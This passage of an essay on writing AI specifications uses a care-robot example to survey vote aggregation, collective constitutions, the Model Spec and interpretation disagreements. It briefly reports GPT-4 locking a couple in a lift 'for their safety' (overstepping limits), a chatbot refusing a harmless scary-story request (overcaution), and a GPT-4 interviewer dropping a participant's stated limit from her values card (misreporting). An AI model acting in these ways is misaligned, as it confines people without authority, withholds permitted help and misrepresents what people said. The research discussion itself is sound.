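In November 2019, more than three years after the scheme's national launch, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The error could be corrected because the statute remained the authority, and anyone with a debt could argue that the software had departed from it. Courts can also partly repair the statute itself. Witt and colleagues explain that Australian judges consider a provision's text together with its context and purpose, and may depart from the literal meaning if these require it.

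The courts' role also affects how legislators write. Witt and colleagues point out that drafters sometimes choose vague words on purpose, so that a law can cover new technology or a judge can apply it to facts nobody foresaw. They can write "reasonable" because somebody will eventually decide what was reasonable. If a designer uses the same word in a robot's specification, there is no judge to interpret it, and the robot's own test for "reasonable" becomes final by default. Even specifications that stay in natural language, such as the constitutions some AI companies write for their models, need someone to interpret them.

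A company could set up a substitute, such as a panel that reviews the robot's calls and can change its rules. The panel would share one weakness with the courts, which can't approve code in advance. Australian courts can hear a matter only if some immediate right, duty or liability is at stake, so someone usually has to suffer from a bad rule first. The panel would also depend on complaints. People who received a false debt had a letter to dispute. But if the robot wrongly decides that its user's fall isn't serious and calls nobody, she may not be able to complain, and her family may never learn that a rule was involved.

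## Turning the verdicts of deliberation into specifications

If a panel could change the care robot's rules, someone would still have to turn its verdicts into new rules. The panel of twelve that considered the robot earlier voted nine to three that consent comes first unless life is at risk. The vote gives the designers a conclusion and shows how much support it had. If somebody took minutes, the designers also have the members' reasons and the objections of the three who voted against.

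Suppose the minutes show that most of the nine wanted people to stay in charge of their own homes. Of the three dissenters, two thought the robot should call for help after any bad fall, and the third thought it should never override a refusal, even to save a life.

A constraint can record the panel's conclusion, "no call without consent unless life is at risk", but it would be the same whether the vote was twelve to none or seven to five. A weight can record the level of support, for example 0.75 for consent and 0.25 for calling, but the robot would then override the user whenever a call scored more than three times as high as respecting her refusal, a rule nobody on the panel proposed. The weight also groups the three dissenters together, although they wanted opposite things.

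A rule with a defeater holds the conclusion and keeps its exception separate, but it can hold a reason only as a condition. If the designers turn "people should be in charge of their own homes" into a condition, the rule might apply only at home, and the robot could call over the user's objections while she is staying with her daughter. None of these forms records who dissented or why. (The veto cores described earlier let dissenters block an option, but they use only rankings and approvals.)

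### When the reasons and the verdict conflict

A group's reasons can also support the opposite of its verdict. Suppose three panel members consider a particular fall after which the user refused help. They agree that the robot should call now if and only if the fall is serious and a serious fall overrides a refusal.

| Member | The fall is serious | A serious fall overrides refusal | Call now |
|---|---|---|---|
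| Joan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malik | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members reason correctly, but the robot calls if the designers encode the majority's reasons and doesn't call if they encode the majority's verdict.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Most of the judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most may also find him not liable. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they could bear the loss of pay. Yet all three vote against buying it, because each rejects a different one of these claims. A specification built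 from the majority view on each claim would require them to buy the guard, which all three oppose.

List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can rule out such conflicts without giving something else up. They consider a group of two or more people who judge two claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They ask for a procedure that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: it accepts any combination of judgments from members who are each rational.
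- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which members hold which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The group must also accept each claim or its negation (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows from what it has accepted (deductive closure). No procedure satisfies all of these requirements.

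The table shows why. Let P be "the fall is serious" and Q "a serious fall overrides refusal". P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", but that implies P, which it rejected. The argument doesn't depend on two out of three being a majority, so a different voting threshold would not help.

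### Ways out

Every escape gives up one of the conditions. Discussion may relax universal domain by bringing the members' views close enough together that the difficult combinations don't arise. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting gives a rational result if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. Suppose Ruth comes to think that a refusal should stand even after a serious fall. Joan, Malik and Ruth then form such a line. Because Malik is in the middle, the majority shares all his judgments, including that the fall is serious but the robot shouldn't call.

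The group can also let a chair decide, which gives up anonymity, or require more than a simple majority, which gives up completeness. If a group votes on k connected claims, accepting only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. With three claims, that means more than two-thirds, which none of the majorities in the table reaches, so the robot gets no instruction. The larger panel's nine votes out of twelve would be enough with three connected claims but not with four, because a claim would then need more than 75 per cent. List and Pettit also consider giving up consistency or deductive closure, but a group that contradicts itself can hardly guide anyone's actions.

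Giving up systematicity suits designers best. The group votes only on the premises, and the conclusion follows from them. Designers do this whenever they ask people for principles and leave a machine to apply them. This is reasonable because the verdict "don't call now" covers one fall, and the robot will have to deal with others. But List and Pettit point out that nothing marks certain claims as the premises. A member who is sure that the robot shouldn't call could reason backwards and conclude that a serious fall doesn't override a refusal. The designers should therefore at least run the derived rule on every case the panel has voted on and tell the panel which of its verdicts the rule reverses.

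### Agreements that leave the reasons open

Many groups avoid the dilemma by never voting on their reasons. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation of it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. He considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect.

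The nine members of the robot panel may have made such an agreement. Suppose four of them value the user's independence, three worry about wasting ambulances on false alarms, and two think people will unplug a robot that overrules them. They agree about ambulances. But if the robot could ring a neighbour instead, the four who value independence would still object, and the three who worry about ambulances would not. A court could leave that question until a case came up, but the designers have to decide now whether "call" in the formula includes neighbours. If they ask the panel, it may no longer have a majority. If they don't ask, they attribute to the panel a position that only some of its members hold.

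Sunstein's later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), describes how people can adopt a constitution together by agreeing on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, even though they disagree about what it requires. All twelve panel members would probably agree that the robot should respect the user's dignity. But a formula needs a test for dignity, and they might not agree on one.

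### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an experiment in 2023 that trained a chatbot on principles from the public. It used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares possible answers against a list of written principles, called a constitution, and the comparisons then train the chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps and who made each choice:

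1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults. The researchers screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI.
2. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the online platform Polis and could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they did not discuss them with each other.
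3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. Software divided the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
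6. Three people merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by consensus. The researchers then reworded the results as 75 instructions to a model.

The scoring required more than a majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The larger opinion group was nearly twice the size of the smaller one. A statement backed by everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one had about 89 per cent support overall but scored only 0.70, so it failed. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group scored 0.74 and passed. The level of support determined which principles entered the constitution, but training gave no extra weight to the most popular ones. The cut-off came from the length of Anthropic's document, which has no connection with how much agreement is enough.

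The researchers aimed to modify participants' statements as little as possible, but rewording changed some statements more than that aim suggests. Participants had said that AI should never control or rule humans. In the constitution, this became "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." The change turned a limit into a matter of degree, much as an engineer does by rewriting a constraint as a penalty. If both candidate answers are controlling, the principle favours the less controlling one. Another participant wrote "Never sexually harass", and the corresponding principle favours the answer "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The participant hadn't said that users' views should decide what counts as harassment.

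Participants voted on each statement separately, so the winning statements could conflict. One principle favours answers that go along with the user's questions "without filter", while another forbids answers that show users how to harm themselves. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

They then trained two chatbots that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public's constitution did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as the one with Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The differences in behaviour often matched the differences between the constitutions. In one published example, the public's chatbot refused a user's request for a scary story about death. One of its principles was to choose the least scary response, though whoever proposed this may have been thinking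 of threatening machines rather than stories. These examples are only suggestive, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that two people who agree with the same Polis statement may not share a value. Their alternative is meant to record the values behind people's opinions. They tested it with 500 Americans, who each chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion.

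A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to when they make such choices. It wrote a "values card" with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could ask for changes. Software merged cards that seemed to express the same value. GPT-4 then wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what was important about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. If a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two values for that type of situation. They then used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by their links, to identify the leading values.

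The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 links. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Links between values can also preserve some expertise that a simple vote would miss. People who had had or considered an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order as more participants joined but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one value on one question, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

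The graph preserves more of people's reasons than a list of approved statements does, but GPT-4 did much of the wording. In the one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, a Christian participant received a card instructing ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that it should do so only for Christians, because encouraging another faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the process was meant to build a shared graph. She finally answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card doesn't include that limit.

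Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because she moved from her opening statement that abortion is murder to something more personal. Many people would also be glad that a public chatbot doesn't follow her limit. But she stated the limit clearly and repeatedly, and a reader who saw only the card would think she had endorsed helping people of every faith.

The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some participants may have responded to a well-told story. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4 per cent of cases, and ignored one small cycle in the links. They had not yet trained a model on the graph.

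### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec states how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave opinions on behaviour that the Spec covers, but they didn't read the Spec itself. OpenAI selected the prompts, and participants ranked four answers to each one and explained their choices.

To find disagreements, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement rate depends partly on how the model interprets the Model Spec, which OpenAI calls "inherently underspecified".

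OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reviewing people's responses, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported each change. As the three panel members show, a proposal could fit people's verdicts but not their reasons, or the reverse. OpenAI doesn't report such a case, but it says the researcher noticed people's concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, and the automated method missed it.

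OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some changes, deferring others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists political content among the areas where the company updated its guidelines. The reviewers also considered risks that participants couldn't see in individual answers, such as large-scale political manipulation under a more permissive rule. That is a sensible reason to depart from people's rankings. But the company did not show participants the final proposals, so it can't know whether they would have accepted these departures or whether the proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also says that changes were less likely to be adopted the higher they stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the least influence over the rules that are hardest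 to override.

According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment as one of its public feedback mechanisms.

### From public objectives to a formula

In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya, Ovadya and colleagues went further and produced a formula for scoring chatbots' answers about mental health. About 300 members of the American public discussed what the answers should achieve and avoid. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support, seven mental health experts refined them, and about 300 other members of the public voted on them. The researchers kept an objective if it had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group they compared. The experts then developed 9 to 27 rules for each type of question, with GPT-4 drafting some of them.

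To score an answer, GPT-4o rates how well it follows each applicable rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The formula averages these ratings, with a weight w for each rule:

score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where a is the rating for each rule. The weight is the share of experts who think the rule will help achieve an objective minus the share who think it will hurt, averaged over all the objectives. It measures how many experts expect a benefit, not how large they expect it to be. Suppose all seven experts think a friendly opening helps a little with every objective. Four of them think a crisis-line number helps enormously, and the other three expect it to make no difference. The opening gets a weight of 1 and the number 0.57. An answer with a friendly opening and no number then scores (1 − 0.57)/1.57, or about 0.27, which counts as good.

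The scores agreed well with expert judgments of 65 answers (a correlation of 0.84). The public didn't judge those answers or vote on the rules, so this test doesn't show that people would approve of the result.

Support for the sets of objectives ranged from 96 to 98 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a mental health policy from an earlier, similar process. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating aims from predictions removes disagreements about what works. That is plausible, but Sunstein's account suggests another explanation: people accept broad aims more readily because each can interpret them in their own way. If so, some of the disagreement would return when the public voted on the rules.

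### What remained of the reasons and the dissent

| Process | Reasons | Level of support | Disagreement | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | None, unless part of a statement | Decides which statements enter | Divisive statements drop out | 75 principles in English |
| Moral graph | Appear on the values cards | A majority creates each link | Unresolved conflicts drop out | 85 cards and 100 links |
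| Model Spec exercise | Help to generate and test changes | Shows where to look for changes | Left for future research | Edits to a document in English |
| Chain of Alignment | Public aims, linked to experts' rules | Decides which aims enter; expert support sets the weights | Divisive aims drop out | A scoring formula |

Most of these processes produce text in ordinary language, and even the scoring formula needs a language model to judge whether an answer follows a rule. The designers of a robot or a chatbot can postpone many of the choices that a temporal-logic formula would require, but those choices then depend on how a model interprets the text.

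All four processes looked for common ground, so disagreement mainly led to omissions. Huang and colleagues' participants divided over whether AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and over the opposite statement, that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement entered the constitution. Someone who reads only the 75 principles can't tell whether the public disagreed about this or never considered it. The researchers published the votes, so others can see the division, but the chatbot's training did not include the votes.

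## Keeping the specification in natural language

The care robot's designers could also do without a formula. They could give a capable language model the user's sentence ("Don't call anyone over my head unless it's serious"), the panel's minutes and a few pages on how a good carer behaves, and let the model work out what to do if the robot finds her on the floor. Her exception for serious cases and the dissenters' reasons would stay in the specification, and nobody would have to choose a heart rate that counts as serious.

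The companies behind the best-known chatbots already write their specifications in natural language. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models had fewer than 350 words in 2022, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). The version published on 21 January 2026 has 84 pages. Its stated primary audience is Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI's Model Spec has about 28,000 words, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). OpenAI calls it a "formal framework" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but it is formal only in the sense of official.

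Anthropic argues that a model must understand the reasons for a rule to act well in situations that the people who wrote it didn't foresee. Its constitution compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgment instead of following a checklist. This is a serious answer to the objection that a list of exceptions is never complete, because a model that knows why the user dislikes unwanted calls may handle a case that nobody listed.

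### How text becomes training

Writing a document doesn't change how a model behaves. The developer has to train the model on it, or have the model consult it while working. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original Constitutional AI procedure step by step:

1. Developers take a model trained only to be helpful and collect its answers to requests that invite harm.
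2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, picked at random, and the original model rewrites the answer. They repeat this several times with new principles.
3. The developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
5. Reinforcement learning pushes the new model towards the kind of answer the judge picks.

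Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its 2026 constitution to generate training examples and to rank answers. OpenAI's human raters follow the Model Spec when they compare answers, and the company also teaches its reasoning models to read the Spec and reason about it before replying.

The translation therefore still happens, but a model does it. Suppose a judge model compares a robot that calls an ambulance for a broken hip with one that waits, and picks the first because it classifies a broken hip as serious. An engineer who writes a test for "serious" makes the same kind of decision, but other people can find the engineer's test and object to it. An 84-page document can also explain how much worse one mistake is than another, but the judge's picks, like those of human raters, only show which of two answers is better. The last stage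 of training therefore has to get its magnitudes from somewhere else.

He and colleagues show how freely a model can interpret short rules. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple who seemed unaware of this asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. Later, under the same rules, it let them out because holding them any longer might do more harm than good.

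### Whether models agree about the text

If a text settles what to do, different models should reach the same verdict when they apply it. He and colleagues tested this by having five open models judge whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two of those 20, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations.

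These numbers probably overstate the problem for actual training. Anthropic's rules are used to choose which of two answers fits a principle better, but He and colleagues reworded them to judge whether a single answer complies. That requires a cut-off, which the rules don't specify. For example, a judge can hardly say whether a soup recipe "clearly recognises" a right to equality.

Courts limit this kind of disagreement with shared principles of interpretation, and He and colleagues turned 12 of these into instructions for the models, such as to read a rule narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no such instruction.

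He and colleagues also had a small model rewrite five disputed rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all readings give the same verdict and 1 if they split evenly. One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required answers to "not promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. But some of the agreement seems to arise because the new rule requires less. The soup recipe now plainly complies, and so might a story that describes torture without comment. The researchers acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not be the one its writers intended.

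In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where principles conflict. They began with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. For more than 70,000 of some 300,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

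That total is little evidence about any one document, because the companies train their models on different ones. The more useful comparison is between five OpenAI models that share the Model Spec. Three judge models read the whole Spec and voted on whether each answer complied. All five models failed in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where they answered alike, and in 9.7 per cent of those where they differed most. If five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. Zhang and colleagues found cases that fit this explanation, such as a request for risky information that could also serve honest research. Answering it broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. Since the researchers designed the scenarios to cause conflict, the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

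The judges also often disagreed, with each pair giving the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time. The pair that agreed least would have agreed about 51 per cent of the time by chance, given how often each found fault. In one case, a chatbot gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they had asked for, which left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because leaving out well-established theories broke the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. People would disagree about that case too, but a court can settle a disagreement between lawyers about a statute.

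Newer models follow their documents more closely. *SpecEval* (2025) covered 16 models, and the best result was 84 per cent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 everyday requests covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

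The model that graded these answers had the Spec and a short note on what compliance meant for each request. In one request, a developer has told a bot to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the note, only a single haiku complies. Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec is sufficient in theory, but the notes make grading more accurate. The scores therefore measure compliance with the Spec as people at OpenAI had already interpreted it for each request.

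Other developers add such rulings to the text. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which models from different companies classify the same conversations under a written constitution. When they disagree, software traces the disagreement to a section and drafts a correction for a person to review. The robot's designers could test the case of a broken hip this way, and might add "a suspected fracture is serious" to the text. They would be asking the user the same question that a formula would have required them to ask, but only after a disagreement revealed it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* likewise proposes pairing principles with varied examples, arguing that telling a model to be "just" doesn't help predict what it will do in a new context.

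### From choices back to text

Text can also be the output of a translation. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from people's choices between pairs of answers and try to recover principles that explain them:

1. A language model sees each pair and the choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles together.
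3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and software counts how often the result matches the person's choice.
5. The principles that match best become the constitution.

To find out how much of the original information survives, the researchers gave a model the constitution and had it predict the choices. Guessing would be right half the time.

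| Choices | GPT-4o with the constitution | GPT-4o without it |
|---|---|---|
| General choices between chatbot answers | 68% | 73% |
| The same choices, reversed | 66% | 27% |
| Group A, who favoured one chatbot unusually often | 77% | 58% |
| Group B, who rejected another unusually often | 61% | 57% |

In the first row, the constitution made the predictions slightly worse. GPT-4o's usual picks already matched most people's tastes, so a score of 68 per cent isn't evidence that the principles contain much. The reversed choices are a better test because the model has to go against its usual picks, and the constitution clearly helped with these. Even so, reversing the usual picks without a constitution would have scored 72 per cent. The figures for the two groups come from the same choices that produced the principles, so they look better than they would on new choices.

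A model can't recover a reason that the choices don't contain. The two women from the first section, who gave the same ranking for different reasons, would make identical choices, so any reason this method proposed would be a guess. Findeis and colleagues warn that very different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that anyone used those principles. They suggest using the method to detect biases. The principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57 per cent of the choices it applied to in two large datasets, which developers would want to know before training on them.

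A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose three recovered principles apply when the robot's user has fallen. Two favour ringing her daughter, and the third, which has the best record of matching her choices, favours waiting. The robot will ring if it follows the majority but wait if it follows the most accurate principle. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining principles on three datasets with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini. A language model given the whole list chose the same answer as a simple majority vote of the principles only 73 per cent of the time. The language model matched people's choices slightly more often than the vote did (64.5 per cent against 60.7), perhaps because it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences. Discarding weak principles and rewriting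 vague ones raised agreement between the two methods to 78 per cent and nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy.

They also measured how much the choice of model affects how a principle is applied. Two different models agreed about 73 per cent of the time on which answer a principle favoured, while a single model judging the same pairs twice agreed with itself about 81 per cent of the time. Changing models therefore adds to the disagreement, but most of it would remain even if the robot's designers always used the same model.

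### Proof, permanence and open terms

Text has the advantage that people can read it. Few people can reliably check a temporal-logic formula, but the robot's user could read a page about unwanted calls and object to a line. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan makes a similar case for publishing model specifications, and adds that developers should report how closely their models follow them. Such reports have to rely on tests, because nobody can prove that a robot will call only when something is serious without first defining "serious" exactly.

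Some evidence suggests that vague wording doesn't help a panel to agree, even though each member can read it in their own way. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) scored a statement as ambiguous if raters disagreed about which concrete cases it permitted, then compared the scores with people's votes in two large public discussions. More ambiguous statements didn't win broader support, and ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The result is tentative because the raters were language models playing people with different views, and the researchers had checked such scores against human raters in only one field. It weakens one reason for leaving a specification vague, but doesn't affect another, which is that open terms can adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw.

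That flexibility becomes a problem when the company replaces the model. The robot's instructions would still say "unless it's serious", but the new model might count a groan as serious when the old one didn't. Developers also have to adjust the wording to suit the model that reads it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update of its Model Spec removed guidance meant for pre-reasoning models.

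Some verification engineers therefore want formal descriptions to be the lasting record. People would use AI to help write an unambiguous specification, audit it carefully and keep it, while other tools produce the code from it. Next year's tools could write entirely different code, and the specification would still mean the same thing. This is a strong argument for a database or a firewall, but a lasting specification for the care robot would also preserve mistakes. A heart-rate test for "serious" would stay in force in every later version. If the user's own sentence were kept instead, a better model might interpret it more sensibly than the old one did.

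The same engineers warn against long specifications because each requirement may interact with every other. The 75 principles of the public constitution, for example, form 2,775 pairs. Human values are especially hard to specify because they didn't evolve to be understandable to a computer. The engineers advise keeping complicated models of people out of the top-level specification wherever possible, which is closer to Anthropic's position than their enthusiasm for formal languages might suggest.

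### Formalising only the hard limits

Both arguments allow a mixed design, with a few firm limits and most decisions left to judgment. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of "hard constraints", including a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic accepts that such rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, so it keeps them for especially high stakes. The constraints are written in English rather than a formal language, so a model still has to decide whether answering a question about growing bacteria counts as help.

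Developers can make more of the judgment visible by dividing a constitution into separate criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a language model to score answers against a rubric derived from a constitution. A reviewer can then see which criterion an answer failed, though what counts as failing still depends on a model.

*CrossAudit* (2026) goes further and sets some limits that no model can override. In this system for checking scientific work done by AI agents, a model from one company audits the output of another company's model against a written constitution. Ordinary software also runs fixed checks and combines the results. If a fixed check fails, the work fails, whatever the auditing model concludes. A person reviews every change to the constitution.

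The care robot could have a similar limit. Suppose its user wears a cancel button, and the phone software doesn't dial while she is pressing it. Given assumptions about the button and the phone, engineers could prove that this holds whatever the language model decides. The model would handle everything else by reading her sentence and the panel's minutes. The designers couldn't protect "never call unless it's serious" in the same way. They could prove that the robot dials only after the model classifies an event as serious, but not that the classification is correct. Formal limits work best for things a machine can register without interpretation, such as a pressed button, an elapsed time or a telephone number.

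Even a button can misrepresent what she wants. If she falls on top of it and can't get up, the software will block a call that she and her daughter would have wanted and the language model would have made. The designers could make the block lapse after ten minutes of continuous pressure, but then someone who meant to refuse help for longer would have to let go and press again.
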